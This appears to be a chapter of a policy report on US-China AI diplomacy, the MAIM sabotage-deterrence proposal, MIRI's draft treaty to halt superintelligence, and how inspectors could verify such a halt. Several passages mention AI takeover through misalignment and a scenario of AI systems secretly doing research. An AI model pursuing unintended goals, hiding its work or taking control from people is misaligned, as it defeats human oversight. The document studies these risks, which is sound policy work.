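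Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account in the Global Times says Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the foreign ministry also recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on super intelligence, but described no specific safety mechanism.

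Bessent reported the most concrete result the next day in an interview with CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

The broad version would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the narrow one would let a general approve an operation on Monday and leave drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the week. The narrow version also wouldn't cover a malfunctioning drone that sank a Chinese patrol boat, because nobody would have launched a major operation. Even when a person is involved, they may do little more than approve a machine's recommendation. Liao warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such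 recommendations unless the two governments define which decisions humans must make.

So far, the only evidence for the pledge is Bessent's word. VOA did not find it in any written statement after the talks, and the Chinese account in the Global Times does not mention it. By contrast, both governments included the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons in their written accounts. Xi's call for AI to stay under human control is compatible with the new pledge but much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the new pledge would work or how anyone would monitor it.

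Trump also announced "joint guardrails" at his press conference on 20 November. WGCU found no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) bases its headline on an NBC interview with Trump, and reports that the two leaders did not discuss what "minimum" would mean. The phrase therefore describes an intention to agree on guardrails, and neither government has published any rules to go with it.

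Even a well-defined pledge would only limit how the two countries use AI. It might make a crisis over Taiwan less dangerous, but it would do very little about the fear of being overtaken.

### Neither government has offered to stop

Trump rejected limits on AI development before the September talks began. He wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". In Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would "control or stifle" the technology. A day later he promised guardrails, but neither he nor Bessent suggested that these would slow American companies, and Bessent said explicitly that competition would continue.

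Chinese officials speak more favorably of regulation, but they also call for development. In May, Guo wanted the two countries to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". In Washington, Xi said they had a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good". People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and also paired development with governance (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). None of these officials proposed that China stop or slow its own work.

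Trump has given two incompatible accounts of what China wants. In the post where he said he would leave AI alone, he called this "China's position also". But Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* says Trump told reporters after meeting Xi that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. Xi might have asked for restraint in private. If he did, Trump seems to have heard it as an attempt to take away the American lead, and a sincere proposal from Beijing for a mutual halt could easily fail the same way.

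Xi's phrase about human control also does not imply a halt, because both countries could develop AI as fast as possible and still keep it under control. A shared fear of losing control might eventually persuade the two governments to stop, which would also reduce the risk of war, but the halt might last only until they learned how to control the technology.

Some American politicians do want to stop. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban ASI. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubted that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. As VOA reports it, both were worried about losing control of AI rather than about great-power war. In the same report, Liao regretted that analysts still had few concrete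 scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

The nuclear talks in Shenzhen also had modest results. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there. They could also put the military pledge in writing or agree on what counts as an AI incident. Neither step would require Trump to give up the AI race, which he thinks he is winning.

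## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Neither the United States nor China has offered to halt its development of frontier AI, but each could try to stop the other's. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat could keep the peace. They expect a superpower to sabotage any rival project that seems about to bring lasting dominance. If every government knows this, none has much reason to attempt such a project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

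"Superintelligence Strategy" is both a forecast and a recommendation. Delaney separates the two, since someone could expect states to sabotage each other's AI and still wish they wouldn't.

### Why rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance

Like *The Manhattan Trap*, the argument for MAIM starts from the fear that a rival's superintelligence would be a threat whether or not its makers could control it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, adds that even the leading state's allies would worry about loss of control.

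They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. So they want governments to direct their threats at a recursion and leave ordinary AI development alone.

They also think sabotage would work, at least for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would need little encouragement to sabotage AI projects. A state could do this without being a serious competitor itself. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the argument,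 suggests that Vladimir Putin might threaten sabotage although Russia has little chance of building the technology first.

Some analysts reject MAIM's starting premise. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites the MAIM paper as an example of hype about military AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment that offers anyone total power. If he is right, governments have much less reason to sabotage each other, but also less reason to halt development.

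### Keeping the sabotage limited

The possible responses form an escalation ladder. A government might begin with espionage, go on to covert interference and open cyberattacks, and only then consider physical strikes on data centres. The most extreme step is to attack targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep governments from escalating to more severe attacks. Each side would tell the other which projects it considers intolerable. Inspections would help distinguish those projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Both sides would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. Neither would protect its AI projects so heavily that the other could no longer disrupt them.

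The last measure addresses Fearon's commitment problem, though it seems perverse. A rising state may be unable to make promises its rival can trust, but it can leave the source of its future strength vulnerable to sabotage. Even without a signed agreement, a government confident that it could disrupt its rival's project in time sees little chance of becoming nearly powerless (a low q in the worked example at the start), much as it would under a halt.

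RAND's advice to spread out and harden data centres is nearly the opposite. It protects the leading state from a limited strike, but it may leave a frightened rival with only more drastic options. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best AI. The choice between exposing and hardening data centres therefore depends on whether a rival that can't sabotage the project would give up or escalate. Nuclear history suggests the rival would usually give up, though no nuclear power has faced a rival whose next weapon might leave it defenceless.

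### A threat to act first

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating reply. The two work differently:

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards AI dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
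| What it threatens | The attacker's society | The AI project, at least at first |
| Evidence needed | Missiles in flight or explosions | A judgement about what a project could become |
| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify restraint more reliably |

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but don't think it counts against MAIM. They say a project's owners can fear sabotage even if they would never learn who was responsible, so MAIM doesn't need the clear attribution that nuclear retaliation does.

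That is true of the fear of losing the project, but sabotage on the escalation ladder is also meant as a warning. A government that doesn't know whether a Chinese attack or a software fault caused a training run to fail hasn't been warned, so covert sabotage communicates much less, although it is safer for the attacker.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison looked better when they wrote, in September 2025, than it did by February 2026, when the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter them.

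### Where to draw the line

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assessed MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the line that triggers a response: a rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, outsiders must be able to monitor it, and the rival must know where it is. The threatening state must also have the means and the will to act, the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits. He considers the line MAIM's main weakness.

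Automation of AI research is gradual. Each new model does a little more of the work, and no single increase looks worth a confrontation. This is "salami slicing", in which a state does something forbidden in steps too small to provoke a response. Abecassis considers drawing the line earlier, when models become capable of automated research. But a model built to write ordinary software gains many of the same skills, and its developers can't reliably predict those skills and can improve the model after its main training. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI progress with a nuclear launch, which everyone can recognise.

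Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would be an obvious enough line, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments can clarify a vague threat through talks or, if those fail, through early and limited sabotage.

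The power grid is a weak parallel. Nobody blacks out a country by accident, so a government loses very little by staying well away from a vague line. But AI companies move closer to a recursion through normal business, because automating their own research makes them more productive. Each government would be tempted to draw the line just beyond what its own companies were doing.

They also disagree about how long a recursion would take. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it could be over before anyone outside had recognised it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. A year might be long enough for even a slow government to act, but a clear line would be useless if the recursion took only three weeks.

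### Knowing when a rival has crossed it

The most direct argument that MAIM could cause a war came from RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Mazarr later restated it, intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

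Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains why intelligence about a rival's progress would be poor. Spies and satellites can follow chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much, and satellites can't photograph it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American policymakers said it had surprised them. Governments could also overestimate a rival's progress. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, for example, and appear to be sprinting towards superintelligence. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that governments could identify the critical threshold in advance. Even good spying may alarm its target, which can't tell whether an agent was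 sent to measure its progress or to steal its work.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the rival is attempting a recursion, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance of a real alarm that year is then 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so about two alarms in three are false. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, about 83% of alarms would be real. These figures are invented, but they show why a government needs a very low false-alarm rate before it can trust an alarm about a rare act.

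In the original paper, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't threaten to punish activity it can't detect without inspections. It would have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which is closer to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for improving it. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack even without such a doctrine. MAIM's early responses are also mild, so a false alarm might only ruin a training run. But officials would presumably make such mistakes more often under a doctrine that requires them to act before they are certain, and the victim might retaliate more severely.

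### Projects that survive

Sabotage may only delay an AI project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can go back to an earlier one. They could also spread the training over many sites. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

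Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that a government that halts its project loses about as much as it would if a rival wrecked the project, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives.

This can be made exact with the scale used earlier, on which the whole prize is worth 10 and an even split is worth 5. Suppose a state that races gets everything if it succeeds. If its rival stops the project, the state goes back to 5, less a cost k. Racing pays when

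(1 − s) × 10 + s × (5 − k) > 5,

where s is the chance that sabotage succeeds. If k is zero, racing pays unless sabotage is certain to work. If the wasted effort costs 0.5, sabotage has to succeed more than 91% of the time to deter it. But if the rival also does wider damage, so that failure costs 5 in all, sabotage only has to succeed more than half the time.

Strategists call the first kind of threat deterrence by denial, because it works by making failure likely, and the second deterrence by punishment. MAIM's designers prefer denial, which is less provocative. Abecassis fears that unreliable sabotage would push governments towards punishment, but he accepts that cautious leaders might avoid a gamble even if it looks favourable on average.

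Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful even if it fails to stop a project. The project's owner would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. A state that hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. The second argument has been weaker since Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, because any owner of an expensive data centre now has an innocent reason to protect it.

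### Threats that nobody believes

China might not dare to carry out the threat, and the United States might know it. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that the United States could not tell whether China's long-range missiles were carrying conventional warheads, so it might mistake a limited strike for a nuclear attack.

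Cyberattacks are safer but could still lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with that threat, Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as proof that vague deterrence works. If it does deter China from attacking the power grid, it might also deter China from attacking data centres, and MAIM would then fail because it depends on China being willing to attack them.

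Threatening sabotage also has a legitimacy problem, because governments today treat AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as the stakes become clearer, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think the escalation ladder builds credibility, because a government that has already taken several small steps is more believable when it threatens the next one.

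Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen the United States or China use threats or sabotage to stop the other's AI development. The simplest explanation is that neither government thinks the other is close to anything it must prevent, which fits what both have said and done in 2026, though covert sabotage might be going unnoticed. MAIM may describe how the two governments would behave if they became frightened, but there is not yet a record of threats made and carried out to support it.

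### The incentive to hurry

A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block an attack. Mazarr says this gives the faster side a veto over MAIM. The threat of sabotage would then give states a reason to race, which it is meant to discourage. For example, if a rival has a 10% chance each month of stopping a project, a year-long project has a 28% chance of surviving, while a three-month project has a 73% chance.

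Hendrycks and Khoja propose making the fastest methods the most dangerous to use. If governments reserve their worst threats for a recursion, a developer has a reason to choose a slower method. In the example, however, the monthly chance of stopping a recursion would have to exceed about 34% before the three-month project became less likely to survive than the year-long one. The rival would also need intelligence good enough to recognise a recursion almost as soon as it began.

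Delaney estimates the odds of each step in this chain. He starts from the 70% chance, mentioned earlier, that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are personal estimates that he treats as largely independent, but he reached them even though he thinks the strategic logic is strong.

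### Sabotage and the case for a halt

If the threat works, it could achieve much of what a halt would, though it would not stop AI from improving. Delaney describes the best outcome as the United States and China slowly advancing together, each ready to disrupt the other if it tried to leap ahead. The danger of preventive war comes from large, sudden shifts in power, which MAIM is supposed to prevent. MAIM would be less satisfying to people who want a halt because they fear losing control of AI.

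The threat of sabotage could also lead both governments to sign an agreement. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and prevent them from succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as the beginning of a system for doing both. A forum proposal, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, would build mutual deterrence into an international organisation that controls computing power.

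In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, inspectors had to catch more than half of all violations to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose the other side could also sabotage a project after discovering it, with an even chance of success, and that successful sabotage reduced the cheater's payoff from 2 to 1. The expected payoff from cheating would then be 4 − 2.5d, where d is the chance of discovery, and inspectors would need to catch more than 40% of violations. The gain is modest and disappears if sabotage starts a war.

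Threats could just as easily prevent an agreement. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might portray negotiating under threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail. Trump already seems to think China wants to stop American progress because China is behind, and a Chinese attack on a data centre would be unlikely to change his mind.

If MAIM fails, the implications for a halt depend on why. If the cause is a vague line, a treaty could largely avoid the problem by drawing the line earlier. Abecassis suggests drawing it at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI, both of which are easier to see than what happens inside a research laboratory, but countries would then give up some harmless and valuable AI too. A treaty could also give inspectors access that spies don't have, which would reduce false alarms.

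The other weaknesses would affect a treaty too. A project hidden well enough to escape sabotage might also escape inspectors. A government afraid to attack a rival's data centre today might be just as afraid after the rival broke the treaty, although an attack would be easier to justify. The RAND critics have turned to other remedies. Mazarr now favours mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it.

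## MIRI's draft agreement: what a mutual halt would require

A threat of sabotage leaves each government guessing which projects its rival will tolerate. A treaty could put the limit in writing. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers, including David Abecassis, who assessed MAIM, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. A conference version appeared in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers concede that no government is ready to sign, and offer the text as a goal to work towards.

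### What the two countries would give up

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the coalition. It would act only by consensus, so each country would have a veto. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

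The main limits apply to the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the computers perform:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Smaller runs | No report or approval needed |

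The upper limit is about a twentieth of the computing estimated to have been used to train GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues counted as near the state of the art in August 2025, used three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. Companies could keep running the 50 to 100 existing models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

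Each country would have 120 days to bring every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and the council could cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

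The ban on research is probably the hardest part to accept. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If research continued at that rate, a training run at the agreement's computing limit would, after four years, achieve as much as a run 81 times as large does today, so the limit would stop very little.

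### Joining, changing and leaving

Members would generally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition, and could pressure those countries with sanctions and visa bans. Taiwan needs special treatment because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's approach to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan does not belong to the treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

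The two council members could amend the agreement by consensus, while other countries could only make suggestions. The agreement has no end date. A country could leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, but it would first have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over.

Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route to such an agreement. The United States and China might begin by jointly promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and only after that would they limit training. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, but neither has proposed the later ones.

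### A text about extinction

The risk of war is a very small part of the case for the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention that AI might undermine deterrence and encourage first strikes, but they think humanity could probably survive such a war. Their main reason for a halt is misalignment, the danger that AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend and take control from people. They add that others may support a halt for different reasons.

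The preamble does not mention war. It describes governments "alarmed by the prospect" that superintelligence would kill everyone. That wording comes almost unchanged from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The two texts differ more in who holds power. The book's treaty has a council of 15 countries that decides mostly by majority, so the others could outvote the United States and China, though any one country can block an amendment by objecting. The later text gives each superpower a veto, which makes the agreement easier for them to accept but leaves other countries with less influence over it.

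MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement gives war more attention, presenting the inspections, dispute procedure and withdrawal rules as alternatives to military action. But the attacker in the *Summary* is a government that fears a superintelligence will escape control, whereas the attacker in Fearon's theory fears a superintelligence that obeys its owner.

The difference affects when the halt could end. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions mainly after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems. They say leaders may also want to require progress on geopolitical instability, but an agreement meant to prevent war would have to require it.

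### How a halt would make war less likely

The agreement could still reduce the risk of war, even if it was written for another purpose. A declining state attacks because it expects a large and rapid loss of power. If neither country can train a much better model or discover how to build one cheaply, neither faces such a loss.

In the worked example at the start, a halt removes the motive for war once it brings a state's chance of becoming nearly powerless below about 12%. The register of chip clusters, which each country must update every 90 days, would also make war less likely, because two governments are less likely to misjudge who is stronger if each knows roughly how much computing power the other has.

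Scher and colleagues want the halt to start before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, so that neither country would have the monopoly that RAND's researchers think a state would fight to keep. Their rules restrict training models much more tightly than using them, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warn that if a model could do so, governments would have to police what people ask it to do, which is more intrusive. AI has improved a great deal since then, so negotiators would have to reassess what existing models can do before relying on the draft.

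### A licence to attack

Article XII allows any member to use cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes against a country, inside or outside the coalition, on "credible evidence" that it is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. The attacker does not need the council's permission. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A harmless but oversized training run could therefore give a rival legal grounds for an air strike, and perhaps an excuse for the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent.

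Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves regardless of any treaty, and that acknowledging this in the text makes it possible to set limits. Force must be a last resort and proportionate to the threat. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. In a dispute, the accused country has five days to clarify what it is doing. This is an improvement on MAIM, where states threaten each other over a line that nobody has agreed on.

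Two of the safeguards look weak. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own strike. Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. A nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed could break that promise at once, and its rival would know this in advance.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet worm, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. If the United States and China caught each other cheating, they would more likely resume the race than start bombing. Article XII may therefore do little to increase the risk of war between them, but it would do just as little to deter cheating. A treaty designed mainly to prevent war could leave out force between the two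 superpowers and instead let each resume development if the other violated it. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, but they think an explicit threat deters better.

### If the halt collapses

A government that broke the agreement could switch its chips from running old models to training new ones, and the other government would have to follow immediately. Both might have more data centres, and better-prepared ones, than when they halted, so the shift in power could be faster than if they had never halted. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and note that scrapping the chips and their supply chain might force a cheat to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they prefer to keep the benefits of existing AI.

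Whether this makes a halt riskier than the race depends on how likely a collapse is and how dangerous it would be. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk of a great-power war over ten years is 10% if the race continues, 2% if a halt lasts and 20% if a halt collapses. The halt is then safer as long as its chance of collapse is below 44%. If a collapse would bring a 40% risk of war, that limit falls to 21%. An agreement with a 3% chance of collapse each year has a 26% chance of collapsing within the decade, so it would reduce the risk of war in the first case but not in the second. The chance of collapse also grows with time, and Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last for decades. At 3% a year, it would have only a 40% chance of surviving for thirty years.

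The rules on withdrawal are meant to prevent a sprint to superintelligence, but they would mostly restrain countries that did not want to build it. A government planning to do so would be very unlikely to give a year's notice and dismantle its data centres first. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

They mention stronger devices that governments could add. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences, or the two superpowers could put their most important data centres in third countries. Each could also install a switch that permanently shuts down the other's clusters. This switch has a serious drawback, since a country about to break out of the agreement could start by shutting down its rival's clusters, and in a crisis each would have a reason to act first. A switch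 that disabled both countries' clusters together would be much safer.

### Who gains from a freeze

China would be agreeing to stay behind, because the United States would keep using its better models and China could not legally train anything to match them. The Soviet Union refused a similar offer in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working.

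Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead and would find it harder to deny China hardware, because the draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members. That would largely reverse current American export controls. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, however, so the United States could still refuse them.

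Suppose the prize is worth 10, and a freeze gives the United States 6 and China 4. In a race, a country that pulls far ahead gets 9.5 and the other gets 0.5. If neither does, each gets 5. If both governments think the United States is 10 percentage points more likely than China to pull far ahead, China expects 4.55 from racing, more than the 4 it would get from the freeze, so it refuses. If the gap is 40 points, China expects only 3.2 from racing and accepts the freeze, but the United States expects 6.8 and refuses. Because the prize is fixed, a freeze that is better than racing for one country is worse for the other.

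A deal is possible because the race is dangerous. If each country also expects to lose 1 from racing, through war or loss of control, both prefer the freeze in either case. The follower's best reason to accept a permanent disadvantage is therefore that the race could leave it far worse off, and the leader's best reason to agree is that it might not survive to benefit from winning. Neither reason will persuade a government that expects to win safely.

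Followers have sometimes accepted such terms. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits that make countries give up existing strength. It restricted Japan to three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had. Japan signed, partly because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans, but many of its naval officers resented the ratio. In 1934 Japan announced it would leave, and the limits expired two years later. A freeze on similar terms might keep the peace for a decade, but it would probably last longer if the follower gained something from it every year, such as access to chips.

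### When other countries catch up

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, and nobody knows how far the frontier was from superintelligence at that time.

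The coalition would keep advanced chips away from outsiders. Chip production depends on TSMC's factories, on a single Dutch company, ASML, for lithography machines, and on two or three companies for the special memory. A country outside the coalition would struggle to rebuild all of that, but it might still buy chips illegally. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American controls.

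The coalition would also depend on countries that have no vote in it, including the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. These three would have to police their most valuable companies under rules that the United States and China could change without them. A wider council like the one in the book's treaty might win their cooperation, but it would weaken the vetoes that make the agreement tolerable to the two superpowers.

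A nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia would be harder to coerce. If the United States and China agreed on what to do about a Russian project, they would at least have little reason to fight each other over it. If they disagreed, either could attack the project on its own under Article XII, and the other might see the strike as a grab for power.

A halt meant to prevent great-power war can still work after some failures, whereas one meant to prevent a misalignment catastrophe can't afford any, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. If a third country merely reached the frontier where the superpowers had stopped, neither superpower would be helpless, and they could resume development together if it went further. To prevent war, the coalition therefore does not need to stop every outsider, as long as both superpowers notice one in time to respond.

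## Verifying a halt: what inspectors could and could not see

To keep the peace, inspectors have to find a secret project before it gives a rival a dangerous lead. If they find it later, their government learns only that it has already fallen behind.

The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a government could turn either into a weapon within weeks. Inspectors of an AI halt would also have a deadline, which would depend on how many chips a violator had hidden and how much computing its project needed.

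### How long a secret training run would take

An Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if it runs at 40% of its maximum speed. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4 and 100 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. With 100,000 such chips, it would take

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. It would take 10,000 chips about 290 days, and 1,000 chips about eight years.

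These times shrink as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the same rate of improvement as MIRI's draft agreement, threefold a year. At that rate, the time needed to match the original run would change as follows:

| Hidden H100-class chips | At the start | After one year | After two years | After four years |
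|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2.6 years | 320 days | 36 days |

Scher and Thiergart want verification to make cheating far harder, for instance so that a banned training run takes more than 100 times as long. Limiting a cheater to 1,000 chips instead of 100,000 would achieve roughly that. But if training efficiency tripled every year, that margin would be gone in a little over four years. A ban on efficiency research might slow the gains to 50% a year, and the margin would then last about eleven years. If AI systems secretly did the research and efficiency rose tenfold each year, the margin would last two years.

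The honest side also needs time to respond. Suppose it has 100,000 chips in declared data centres and takes 60 days to confirm the cheating, decide what to do and prepare its own training run, which then takes 29 days. It has to discover the project by about day 200 to finish no later than a cheat with 10,000 chips. If training efficiency triples each year, after two years the cheat needs only 32 days, and the honest side would finish later even if it discovered the project on the first day. It would be one or two months behind, depending on whether it also had the better training methods. A gap that short matters only if AI is advancing extremely fast, so early detection matters most in an intelligence explosion, when the motive for preventive war is also strongest.

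Shorter projects are also harder to catch. If inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering a secret training run in any given month, they have an 88% chance of discovering one that lasts 290 days, but only a 21% chance of discovering one that lasts 32 days. In practice they would have more time, because a cheat must first collect the chips, install them and find power for them.

### Finding the chips

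In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

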